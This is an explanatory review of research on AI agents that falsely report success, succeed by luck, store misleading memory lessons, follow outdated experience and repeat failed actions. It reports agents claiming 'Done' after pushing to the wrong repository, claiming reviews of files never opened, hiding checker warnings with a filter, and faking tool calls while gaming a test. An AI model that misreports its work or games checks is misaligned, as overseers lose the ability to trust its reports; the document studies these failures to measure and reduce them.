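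In a separate collection, the researchers classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The rest misdescribed something the agent had observed, credited a result to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. The collection includes only errors that a user noticed, so the shares may differ among errors that nobody caught.

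The agents rarely made up the work they reported. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production, but the health check was for the previous version, which was still running. Busy reviewers look for passing tests and healthy services. Both results were real, but neither showed that the change had reached the right place.

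Research leaves even more room for overstatement than work that simply passes or fails a test suite, because research results are usually a matter of degree. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, recent frontier models achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain, and their write-ups overstated these results. The test covered one human method and a few models, so it doesn't show how often agents overstate research results in general.

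### Finishing a task and declaring it finished

An agent can also fail to report a success. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored completion and reporting separately. Twenty models controlled a simulated robot through 1,000 household tasks, seeing only camera images and getting no signal that an action had worked. For full credit, an agent had to reach the goal and then end the task with a correct report, which software checked against the true state of the house.

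Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of tasks. Doubao both reached the goal and reported correctly in 37.1% of tasks, but InternVL in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 tasks where InternVL reached the goal, it used up its remaining steps without reporting, mostly by continuing to move around. A benchmark that scored only the final result would count these runs as successes, while one that required the agent to stop would count them as failures to do the task.

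Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite fault: it ended 69.9% of its tasks with a report that did not match the state of the house. In the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, 65% to 88% of the false claims of success came when the robot had made no progress towards the goal.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

In AppWorld, the share of failures that agents reported as successes fell as tasks got harder, from 88.2% at the easiest of three difficulty levels to 76.0% at the second and 70.1% at the hardest. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR finding that cheating by agents is concentrated on METR's hardest tasks. Both findings can be true despite the apparent conflict.

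Advani measures false successes as a share of failures, and agents fail more often on harder tasks. Suppose agents fail at 20% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. At Advani's rates, 100 easy attempts would produce about 18 false successes, and 100 hard attempts about 42. A user would see more false successes on the hard tasks, even though agents are more likely to admit a failure there.

Cheating and false success can occur separately. An agent that exploits a flaw in a test may pass it, so the benchmark records no failure, while an agent that stops too early and reports success has not necessarily cheated. On AppWorld's easiest tasks, agents that falsely reported success had made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks they had made 51 calls, compared with 34. The agents seem to have stopped without checking on the easy tasks,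 and to have searched for a long time and then claimed success anyway on the hard ones. The second pattern is closer to what METR describes, though the AppWorld agents are much older than the models METR studied in 2026. To settle how cheating relates to false success, a study would need to count both on the same attempts and report rates per attempt as well as per failure.

### Does the agent believe its report?

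An agent may report a false success because it believes it succeeded, or despite having reason to doubt that it did. A mistaken agent needs better evidence, while an agent that disregards its doubts may need different training rewards. "Belief" here means whatever guides the agent's other behaviour, such as the probability it would give in private or its willingness to bet on the result.

There is good evidence that agents often sincerely misjudge their work. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the copies that reviewed finished patches had no report of their own to defend, but they still gave failed patches high odds of being correct. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to check, the runs that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if the model had recognised a familiar argument and not read the one in the file. In some of Chen and colleagues'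 tasks, the robot only had to look at an object and report its state, such as whether it was on or off. Neither answer would have made the agent look more successful, but Claude Sonnet 4 reported correctly in only 45.6% of these tasks.

Mistaken belief does not explain many overclaims well. The agent that opened only one of 240 proofs had the evidence against its report in its context. False claims of a complete review were also roughly equally common whether the agent had covered under a tenth of the material or almost everything. If agents were losing track of a few files, these false claims should be most common when only a few files were missing.

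An agent may write the sentence that usually ends a review without consulting its records, so this does not prove that the agents consulted them and lied. Chen and colleagues raise the same possibility for the reports of success at zero progress. The model may report success by default when it ends a task, or it may have misjudged the scene, and their data can't distinguish the two.

Smyth and colleagues' strongest evidence of deliberate deception comes from METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Misjudging its work would not lead an agent to fake a tool call. But this was an extreme case, and it reveals little about how often agents are insincere when they report finishing ordinary tasks.

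One agent in Yang's study ran a code checker and filtered its output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". It saw "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." A later check found an error and showed that the same summary line can appear alongside warnings. The agent had seen no sign of trouble, but its own filter would have hidden any.

The evidence suggests that whether a false report of success is sincere depends on what the claim is about. When an agent falsely claims that its code works, the record often contains nothing that contradicts the claim, and sincere overconfidence is enough to explain the error. When it falsely claims to have opened a file, the record shows that it did not, so the agent either failed to consult the record or disregarded it. In AppWorld, no agent marked a success as a failure, but overconfidence and insincerity would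 both produce that pattern.

Three experiments would better separate the explanations, and none of these studies ran them in full. In one, researchers would copy the agent's context just before the final report and let the first copy write the report. They would ask the second copy for the probability that the task is complete and reward it for accuracy. If the first copy reports success and the second gives 40%, the report does not express the agent's best estimate. Because the habit that produces the report may also inflate the stated probability, the second copy should also face a choice with consequences, such as whether to pay for one more check.

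In another experiment, before the final report, the software could show the agent a list of the files it never opened. If the false claims then disappear, the agent had lost track or had not looked. If they persist, missing information can't be the reason. Chen and colleagues ran a partial version by telling agents when an object was out of reach or the path was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, which suggests that many had occurred because the model lacked the information that its actions had failed. GPT-5.4's fell by only 3.6 points and stayed above 50%. Those remaining reports could still be honest errors, because the signals did not show whether the robot had reached its goal.

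Finally, researchers could give agents the same record but tell some that an auditor will compare the report with their tool calls, and others that a manager will skim it. The audit warning might also make agents check the record more carefully, so both groups should first list the files they opened. If the lists match and the reports still differ, the agents are adjusting their claims to the reader.

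## Lucky results, and the lessons agents store from them

Suppose an agent exports a company's sales records every night and can use tool A or tool B. Tool A succeeded in 204 of its last 240 runs (85%), and tool B in 144 of 240 (60%). The agent picks A, and it fails. A's success rate drops only to 84.6% (204 of 241), so the agent should pick A again tomorrow. But if the agent stores a note such as "when A fails, switch to B", it may start tomorrow's session with the worse tool.

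The agent made a good choice and had bad luck. Blaming the choice would be *outcome bias*, judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew beforehand. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied this bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). It also leads agents to give undeserved credit for a *lucky success*, a good outcome from a poor decision or process that would often fail if repeated. One such misjudgment stored in an agent's memory can affect many later sessions.

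### How often agents succeed by luck

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois built *AgentLens* to grade how coding agents arrive at patches that pass their tests. They collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They kept the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs, which left 1,815 runs, including 1,136 that passed.

The software labels every action in a run as exploring, editing, verifying or bookkeeping. It merges other passing runs on the same task into a branching reference map of routes that worked. It scores the run from 0 to 100, mostly on how much of a known route it covered and how steadily it moved from exploring to editing to verifying. A passing run that scores below 47 counts as a "lucky pass". There were 122 of these, or 10.7% of all passes, and they fall into five categories.

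| Category | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | Retried or went in circles until something worked |
| Incomplete | 41 | Made an apparently partial fix that the tests accepted |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Finished within eight steps and ran no tests |
| Different but valid | 15 | Took a sound route that was missing from the reference |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Explored at great length without focus |

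In one case of excessive exploration, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix, ran the tests successfully at step 43, and then spent 57 more steps rereading the same directories. Lucky passes made up 23.2% of GPT-4.1's successes but only 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 18.7% and produced 17 of the 19 minimal, unverified passes.

These rates depend heavily on the grading, which has several weaknesses. The 15 different-but-valid passes weren't lucky, and the rate falls to 9.4% without them. When the researchers rebuilt the references from a different selection of passing runs, the rate was 8.3%. The cutoff of 47 came from a pilot study, where roughly that value of a related score best separated passing runs from failing ones, so a lucky pass is a passing run that resembles a failing one. Five software engineers and two language models checked the labels for 200 individual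 actions, and the software's labels matched their consensus 94% of the time, but nobody checked whether the runs labeled lucky were in fact lucky.

Some details fit badly with the idea of luck. Every kind of wasted effort the researchers tracked was more common in the best-scoring passes, probably because those runs were longer, even though the researchers describe lucky passes as full of loops and blind retries. When blind retries occurred, they did waste more steps in lucky passes (11.4 on average, against 2.7). Two of the example passes contain no edit to the source code. Both concern a bug in the Requests library, which accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes. A run that changes nothing shouldn't fix a bug, so either the logs are missing an edit or the verdicts are wrong.

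The researchers also didn't rerun any lucky passes to see whether they would fail. Six of the minimal, unverified passes were by Opus 4.6 on the same scikit-learn task. A quick fix that works six times looks more like skill without checking than luck, though the paper doesn't report how often Opus failed that task. The data include about five runs per model on each task, enough for a first test of whether models with lucky passes on a task fail it more often than models with orderly ones. Until someone runs that test, 10.7% is best read as the share of passes with an untidy, unverified or unusual process. Some of these are surely lucky, and any memory system or training set that keeps every passing run will include them alongside the sound ones.

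### A chance failure, a lesson and the next choice

To test whether agents' lessons preserve the effects of luck, a researcher has to know which results were due to luck. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) therefore chose the results in advance. The experiment used 256 invented situations like the nightly export, each with two tools that cost the same. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its logged runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

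1. Nakayashiki wrote a short record of a previous run, in which an agent chose either the better or the worse tool and the tool either succeeded or failed with a temporary error.
2. A model read this record and wrote a lesson from it. It followed the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system that has one set of instructions for successes and another for failures.
3. A new session of the same model received the full log, the previous run's result and one stored note. The note was the lesson from step 2, a lesson from the same choice with the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact.
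4. The session named the tool it would call first in the next run.

Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before the main experiment and collected 90,084 answers from 11 models. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool.

| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With the lesson from the opposite result | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
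| Better tool failed | **11.6%** | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

After a chance failure of the better tool, agents given the lesson chose the worse tool about 29 times as often as agents given an irrelevant note. Both groups had the same log, in which the better tool still had a clearly better record. The harm came from the lesson and the reported failure together. When agents read the same lesson but saw that the previous run had succeeded, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

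A lesson by Qwen 3.8 Max suggests how this happens. The model recommended trying the other backup tool at once if the first one failed, which is sensible within a single run. In the next session, the agent was starting a new run and nothing had failed yet, but it applied the advice anyway and began with the worse tool. Grok 4.7 went further in its lesson, calling the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check". The agent that read this lesson gave up a tool with an 86% success rate for one with 66%. In another situation, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the better tool.

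After a chance failure, Qwen chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment can't show whether the Claude models wrote better lessons or were better at ignoring bad ones.

Filtering out lessons that name the worse tool would not reliably catch the harmful ones. Opus named the worse tool in 67% of the lessons it wrote after these failures, but none of them led it to choose that tool. Grok never named the worse tool in its lessons but still chose it 10.5% of the time. Nakayashiki also planted a bare instruction to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 never followed it and Grok followed it in 4 of 1,024 answers, but their own lessons led both models to choose the worse tool. A test that used only planted instructions would have missed this problem.

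### When a failure might mean something

In half of the situations, the log included a statement that failures are independent, one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in those situations and 18.1 points in the rest. Because the two groups contain different situations, Nakayashiki presents the comparison as a description, not a test of the statement. It still matters for interpreting the 11.6%, because when a log doesn't rule out lasting faults, it is reasonable to wonder whether a tool that just failed is broken.

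That doubt justifies switching only if a lasting fault was likely enough to begin with. Suppose tool A succeeds 85% of the time when it works and always fails when it is broken, and tool B succeeds 60% of the time. After a failure, switching to B is the better choice only if the chance that A is broken is above 29%. For a single failure to raise the chance that high, the agent must have put it at at least about 6% before the run. The agents in these sessions had read that both tools were working that day and that the log had been stable for months, so 6% seems high.

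The lesson added no new evidence of a fault, because the model wrote it from information already in the session. Sessions with an irrelevant note included the same failure and kept the better tool 99.6% of the time. However, the sessions had no information about where their notes came from except that they were from earlier runs, so they might have treated a lesson as evidence of experience that wasn't in the log.

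### Why lucky successes did so little harm

After a lucky success with the worse tool, the lesson made almost no difference. Nakayashiki measures the lesson's effect with an interaction, which is how much more the previous result changes the choice when the session has the lesson than when it has an irrelevant note. Using the rates in the table, the interaction for the worse tool is (0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.5. For the better tool, it is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 points.

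Lessons can do harm even when the interaction is small, because the subtraction cancels any harm that doesn't depend on the result. If lessons from successes and from failures each sent 5% of sessions to the worse tool, the interaction would be zero. In this experiment, all the rates after a run with the worse tool were below 0.5%, so lucky successes did very little damage.

But the experiment made lucky lessons easy to resist, because in every session the agent could see hundreds of logged runs in which the lucky tool had done worse. An agent that skips its tests and succeeds anyway usually has no log of how often skipping tests goes wrong. It may also store the same lucky shortcut many times, whereas agents in the experiment read a single lesson once per session. Even with the log, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 cases after reading a lesson from a lucky success, and in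 none after reading an irrelevant note.

The wording of the instructions may partly explain the difference between good and bad luck. After a failure, ReasoningBank's instructions require the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it next time, which assumes something was wrong with the run. The scripted runs also differed, because the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but not the worse one.

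Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that lucky successes are the main danger to an agent's memory. Unlucky failures are also generally harder to correct. An agent that wrongly trusts the 60% tool will keep using it and has a 78% chance of seeing it fail at least once in the next three runs. An agent that wrongly abandons the 85% tool gets no more results from it and may keep using the 60% tool indefinitely. This changes if the checker is lenient, because a shortcut that produces bad work but passes the check will keep adding successes to the agent's record, so further use never corrects the mistake.

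### Changing the instructions for writing lessons

Nakayashiki tried two revised sets of instructions. One added a note asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The other was neutral, had the same wording after successes and failures, and let the model conclude that nothing needed to change. The table gives the share of sessions that chose the worse tool after a chance failure, for the six models most affected and for all 11 together.

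| Model | Original instructions | With the note on judging decisions | Neutral, with a no-change option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| **All 11 models** | **11.6%** | **7.5%** | **3.1%** |

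Neither revision helped Mistral. In one case it had the note on judging decisions but still advised switching tools after an error "even if the first tool has higher historical reliability". The neutral instructions did better overall, but they differ from the original in two ways, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

The larger gap is that no failure in the experiment reflected a real change in a tool's reliability. An agent that learns to discount single failures should do well when failures are due to chance, but may be slow to notice a broken tool. Measuring that effect would require a second set of situations in which a failure does mean the tool has become unreliable, with the same instructions used in both sets.

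### When the agent grades its own memories

The reported results in Nakayashiki's experiment were always true, but an agent that grades its own attempts can store false ones. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions and had them mark their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. The procedure for determining the true answers varied, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

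The researchers then tracked the grades in a full memory system. An agent wrote database queries to answer 1,534 questions from BIRD, a benchmark with an official check. For each question, it retrieved the four most similar past questions, along with the queries it had written for them and the grades it had given. It then wrote a new query, graded it and stored it. The agent marked 90% of its correct queries as correct, but also 76% of its wrong ones. A correct query was only 1.2 times as likely as a wrong one to be graded "correct", so the grade is weak evidence that a query is right.

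These errors then cause more errors. Asadolahi and colleagues estimated how often the agent would fail if all its trusted memories were right, and how much wrong memories add to its failures. Their figures imply this sequence.

1. With no wrong memories, the agent would get 32% of queries wrong. After grading, 28% of the queries it marked as correct would be wrong.
2. Each additional 10 percentage points of wrong memories raises the error rate by 3.8 points. With 28% wrong memories, the agent gets 43% of queries wrong.
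3. At that error rate, 39% of newly trusted memories are wrong, which raises the error rate again.
4. The process settles when 45% of trusted memories are wrong.

The actual share was 42%, much closer to this prediction than to the 28% expected without feedback. The estimate in step 2 comes from comparing questions that retrieved more wrong memories with questions that retrieved fewer. Difficulty could explain some of that relationship, since hard questions might also retrieve worse memories. But the relationship held within each difficulty level, so difficulty is less likely to be the whole explanation.

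Having another model regrade the memories helped little. In the factual memories, the correlation between stored grades and truth was 0.22. Regrading by GPT-5.4 raised it to 0.32, and regrading by the smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano, lowered it to 0.06. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. Rescaling the grades can't help, because it can't separate two memories with the same grade.

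Asadolahi and colleagues argue that model judges fail because they share the agent's blind spots. They report that the errors in GPT-5.4's grades correlated at 0.31 with the errors in the agent's own grades. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measure both sets of errors against the same true answers. If half the answers are right and two graders each decide by tossing a coin, their errors will have a correlation of 0.5, even though the graders share no blind spots. It would be more informative to check, among wrong answers only, whether the second judge accepts the same ones as the agent. The comparison of results before and after regrading doesn't have this problem, and it clearly favours outside evidence.

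For the database agent, the researchers used three checks that need no answer key. They flagged a stored query if it crashed, timed out or gave different results when repeated; if it returned nothing when the question called for an answer; or if it searched for a name that wasn't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied the name from another memory. About 90% of the flagged queries were wrong. The system changed their grades but left the queries in memory.

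With these corrections, the agent answered 56.9% of questions correctly, compared with 54.0% with its own grades and 52.4% with no memory. These are averages over two orderings of the questions, in which the corrections gained 1.9 and 3.9 points over self-grading. Self-graded memory was still slightly better than none, but the inflated grades removed more than half of the benefit the agent could have had.

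### One attempt or several

An outside checker can also approve a lucky answer. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such cases in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. An agent may answer "N/A" or "None" after an incomplete search or a technical failure, and the benchmark may count the answer as correct. The memory system then stores the attempt as a success. On later tasks, the agent is more likely to stop searching early and answer "N/A" again.

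Hippo is a memory system designed to avoid this. A model judge examines the agent's reasoning as well as the result, and treats a right answer reached for the wrong reasons as something to learn from, like a failure. Replacing this judge with plain labels of success and failure lowered success rates by 1.8% to 8.5% across the five websites. The largest drop was on the map site, which also had the most lucky "N/A" answers.

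Hippo also runs the agent eight times on each task and compares the attempts before it writes a lesson. An approach that succeeds in 30% of single attempts has only about a 1% chance of succeeding in at least six of eight. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on WebArena was 64.2% without memory, 61.3% with lessons written separately from each attempt, and 70.1% with lessons that compared attempts. Song and colleagues caution that the two kinds of lessons may also have differed in number and length.

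Some of this gain may depend on how similar the tasks are. In one example, the agent learned from a GitLab task to ignore a misleading link for inviting team members. It then succeeded in all eight attempts at each of four closely related tasks, which it had never solved without the lesson. Eight attempts also take a lot of compute, and repeated attempts help even if the agent stores nothing. On four of the websites, the agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts but solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight tries. Song and colleagues therefore argue that any memory system should have to beat simple retries.

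### Good lessons that have gone out of date

A lesson from a well-earned success can also mislead if the tool has since changed. Xiong and colleagues found that agents that see records of similar past tasks tend to produce outputs similar to the recorded ones, and called this *experience-following*. It is useful when the records are right, but it also spreads their errors. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the records are right at first and a tool then changes without notice.

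In one of their cases, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renames the field "guests". The next time the agent schedules a meeting, the tool description lists "guests", but the agent writes "attendees" again. The service accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and saves a meeting with no participants. The agent reports that it has scheduled the meeting.

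The researchers tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, on several changes of this kind. In some tests, the documentation fully explained the current version of the tool. In others, it left out the meaning of a value, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or lowest.

| Earlier experience with the tool | Success with complete documentation | Success with incomplete documentation |
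|---|---|---|
| None | 88–100% | 63% |
| From the current version | 100% | 100% |
| From before the change | 26–49% | 23% |

Experience made most agents stop checking the documentation. At most 6% of experienced agents searched it before acting, whether or not their experience was valid. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task in the conversation and 26% of the time after ten. An agent that counts each past success as evidence of its competence will therefore be most confident where a silent change does the most harm. When the documentation was complete, agents reported the task done in 347 of the 348 failed runs, so a memory system that accepts such reports would store those failures as successes.

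Warning the agent with a version number in the tool descriptions and a notice that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation worked almost perfectly when the researchers put it next to the request, but only if the documentation contained the answer. The most reliable remedy was to have the agent read back what the service had stored and correct any mismatch. That raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but took more than twice as many model calls as a task done with valid experience.

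Agents also copied checks from their past, so following experience can protect an agent if that experience includes a check. In another test, Xu and colleagues wrote the history of the earlier task themselves and included a step where the agent read back its result. After seeing this history, 84% of agents read back their own results in the new task, compared with 30% of agents that had done the earlier task themselves. The success rate when the experience was out of date rose from 46% to 88%.

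These services were small and artificial, with one change at a time, and the changes never caused an error message. If a service rejected the old field name, the agent would at least see a failure. Unlike the chance failures in Nakayashiki's experiment, that failure would be real evidence of a change, and the agent should respond to it.

### What a stored lesson should record

An agent can't tell from one result whether it was lucky, so its memory should keep the facts a later session would need to judge that. For the failed export, the entry might look like this.

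| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Called tool A first for the nightly export |
| Known beforehand | A had succeeded in 204 of 240 runs and B in 144 of 240; both cost the same |
| Verdict | Fail |
| Checker | A's own message, "service temporarily unavailable"; nobody checked whether the file arrived |
| Trials | One failure, which brings A's record to 204 of 241 |

The first two fields separate the quality of the decision from its result. The software around the agent should save them before the result arrives, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and language models show similar effects.

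A later session can use the checker's name to judge how much weight the verdict deserves, and can sometimes see from it that the result is unknown. In one of its lessons for Nakayashiki, Opus 5.5 noted that a missing confirmation from a shipping tool doesn't mean the booking failed, and advised looking up the booking before anyone makes another.

Recording the number of trials helps keep an agent from treating a single failure as a rule. When the same thing happens again, the software should update the count instead of adding another lesson, so that ten notes about one failure don't look like ten failures. Hippo's results support merging entries but not rewriting them freely. The success rate was 70.1% when new lessons only accumulated, 72.9% when the system could replace overlapping or conflicting ones, and 54.6% when it could repeatedly edit and merge old entries.

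Xu and colleagues' results suggest adding a date, the tool's version and a check to repeat to each entry. The check is probably the most valuable, because agents mostly ignored version labels but copied checks. Any advice in the entry should also state when it applies. Qwen might not have started the next run with the worse tool if its entry had said "Try B if A fails during this run."

No one has tested a record of this kind against ordinary lessons. In Nakayashiki's experiment, the agent already had the log and the previous result in every session but still followed a bad lesson in some, so facts may need to replace the advice rather than accompany it. Nakayashiki proposes a first test in which the stored note reports the failure in the same format as a lesson, but without interpretation or advice.

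## Why agents keep to a failing approach or give up too soon

An agent whose work is going badly can continue, start again or stop. It should compare these options by the chance of success times the value of success, minus the resources each would still need. The resources it has already used should not affect the choice, because no option recovers them.

Suppose success is worth 10, and continuing the current approach or starting over would each use further resources worth 3. The current approach has a 20% chance of success, and a fresh start has a 35% chance.

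| Option | Chance of success | Cost still to come | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 20% | 3 | −1 |
| Start again | 35% | 3 | +0.5 |
| Stop | – | 0 | 0 |

The agent should start again. But if it wrongly gives the current approach a 60% chance of success, continuing seems to be worth 6 − 3 = 3, so it carries on and loses 1 on average. It can make this mistake even if it gives no weight to its past effort.

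The damage depends on which estimates are too high. If the agent overrates both options by 25 percentage points, it still prefers the fresh start, at 60% against 45%. But if the true chances are 10% for continuing and 20% for a fresh start, both options lose money, and the inflated estimates of 35% and 45% make both look profitable, so the agent keeps working when it should stop. An agent that overrates only its current approach will instead restart too late. Khullar and colleagues found that models favour code written earlier in the same conversation, which suggests that agents may overrate their current approach in particular.

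Past effort does matter if it has reduced the remaining work. If finishing subtracts only 1 from the expected payoff, continuing at a 20% chance of success is worth +1, which is better than the fresh start. An agent that continues a long run is therefore not necessarily making a sunk-cost error.

A failing approach can also mean that a fresh start is less likely to succeed. If the trouble came from one unlucky edit, a fresh start still has a 35% chance of success, but if the agent doesn't know how to do this kind of task, the next attempt will probably fail too. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra nearly always got the same result when it repeated a task, so restarting would rarely have helped.

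A test that takes little effort can be better than any of the three options. Suppose the test subtracts 0.5 from the agent's gain and reveals for certain whether the current approach can succeed. There is a one-in-five chance that it can, in which case the agent finishes and gains 7. Otherwise the agent starts again, which is worth 0.5. The average gain is 1.8 before subtracting the 0.5 for the test and 1.3 after, compared with 0.5 for restarting at once.

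### How often agents repeat failed actions

*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated environments with hidden rules. In one environment, the agent must switch on every light, but each light responds only when the others are in a particular state. Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded in 44% of runs without the rules and in every run when the prompt included them. In another environment, the agent must install compatible versions of software packages without seeing which versions conflict.

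The researchers read 47 of Gemini's failed runs, about a quarter of its failures in the three environments that have a pass mark. A run could have several faults.

| Fault | Runs, out of 47 |
|---|---|
| Poor exploration | 38 |
| Failure to use information from earlier in the run | 27 |
| Repeating invalid actions despite negative feedback | 13 |
| Poor planning | 2 |

Poor exploration mostly meant settling on an explanation without testing it. Suppose light 3 works only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. An agent that switches on light 2 and then succeeds with light 3 may conclude that only light 2 matters, then get stuck later when light 1 is on. Outright repetition occurred in 28% of the poor-exploration failures.

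*TIDE* (2026) measures repetition across whole runs. Its *loop ratio* is the share of an agent's actions that immediately repeat a sequence that has just brought it back to where the sequence began. A single action that changes nothing counts as such a sequence. In FrozenLake, a small grid maze, the loop ratio was 63% for Mistral-7B and 32% for Qwen3-4B. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was at most 0.2% in all five text environments.

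Large models can still loop when they operate a graphical interface. In recorded runs on Android phones, Qwen3-VL-235B had a loop ratio of 33%. The software detects loops by comparing screenshots, so it may miss small changes and count some real progress as looping. Agents do worse in runs with loops, but a hard task could cause both the loop and the failure.

Government AI institutes from several countries compared two openly released models, labelled Model E and Model F, on hacking puzzles (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

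| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Made the same tool call at least three times in a row (share of runs) | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Repeated nearly the same reasoning in consecutive turns (share of runs) | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Gave up (share of failed runs) | under 10% | about 40% |
| Success rate on the easier puzzles | 67.5% | 56.5% |

Some of this repetition may be harmless. In one published example, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which could be steady progress through a text-based maze. In another, Model E wrote "I am giving up" in consecutive turns because it was trying to stop but the system no longer responded to its tool calls.

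In real runs, models get stuck in different places, which makes them hard to compare. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore took recorded runs in which an agent had kept repeating itself, froze each run just before the next decision, and asked several models what to do next. The model o4-mini judged whether each answer broke out of the repetition. Among the 11 models with complete results, the rate of clear failure ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B. The judge agreed with human ratings on only 76% of a sample from the whole benchmark, so small differences between models mean little.

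Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. The larger ones had loop ratios near zero, which suggests that exact repetition may be rarer in the strongest agents of late 2026. The OdysseyArena failures suggest that a subtler problem, sticking with an untested explanation, can persist even when agents no longer repeat the same actions.

### Do agents fall for sunk costs?

People often put more money into a failing project because they chose it. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave o4-mini a classic test of this tendency. The model played a finance executive who invested $10 million in one of two company divisions, learned how that division had done over the next five years, and then divided another $20 million between the two.

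The model gave the division it had chosen $4.65 million on average if that division had done badly and $14.41 million if it had done well. When a predecessor had made the failed investment, the model gave the division $5.18 million. It therefore gave slightly less to its own failed choice than to a predecessor's, whereas a sunk-cost effect would have made it give more. In 500 trials as an adviser, it never endorsed an executive's plan to reinvest in a failing division.

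The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. According to the paper, pairs of equals favoured the failing division in 249 of 251 trials, while pairs in which one copy only advised the other did so in 115 of 249.

Inconsistencies in the paper's figures cast doubt on this result. The paper gives the average share of money for one division as 46% in the unequal pairs and 99% in the equal pairs, but 49% overall, which is impossible for two groups of nearly the same size. It also gives about 68 as the number of escalations expected in each group if the relationship made no difference. The reported totals imply about 182, and 68 is the expected number of pairs that did not escalate. This mix-up may be only in the text, but if someone swapped the labels during the analysis, equals almost never escalated.

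In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed one division for over twenty years. The division was in decline, and the executive's stock options and reputation depended on it. The executive was also going through a divorce and paying a child's college fees. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget.

This result doesn't establish a sunk-cost bias. The stock options gave the executive a financial reason to support the division, and a model playing the executive well should take that into account. The prompt also described a person deeply attached to the project, so the model may just have written what such a person would do.

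Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gives evidence that models can produce a bias on request. Bose ran well-known psychology experiments on the open model gpt-oss-120B, varying whether the prompt named the experiment and whether the scenario was a textbook one or newly invented. In a conformity test, the model never joined a group in giving an obviously wrong answer when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model joined the group 83% of the time in the textbook version, sometimes stating the right answer before giving the group's answer instead. Adding a one-sentence personality description could remove or reverse some effects, and Bose treats such results as responses to an instruction.

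The sunk-cost effect never appeared in Bose's experiments. According to Bose, it makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue a project. Bose also cites a study of eight models that found weak or negligible effects.

Two variants of Barkett and colleagues' last experiment would help separate bias from obedience. In one, the executive would own stock options in the failing division but never have backed it. In the other, the executive would have backed the division but have nothing to gain from its success. If only the first executive favours the division, the model is following the character's interests. If the second does too, past commitment affects at least how the model plays the role.

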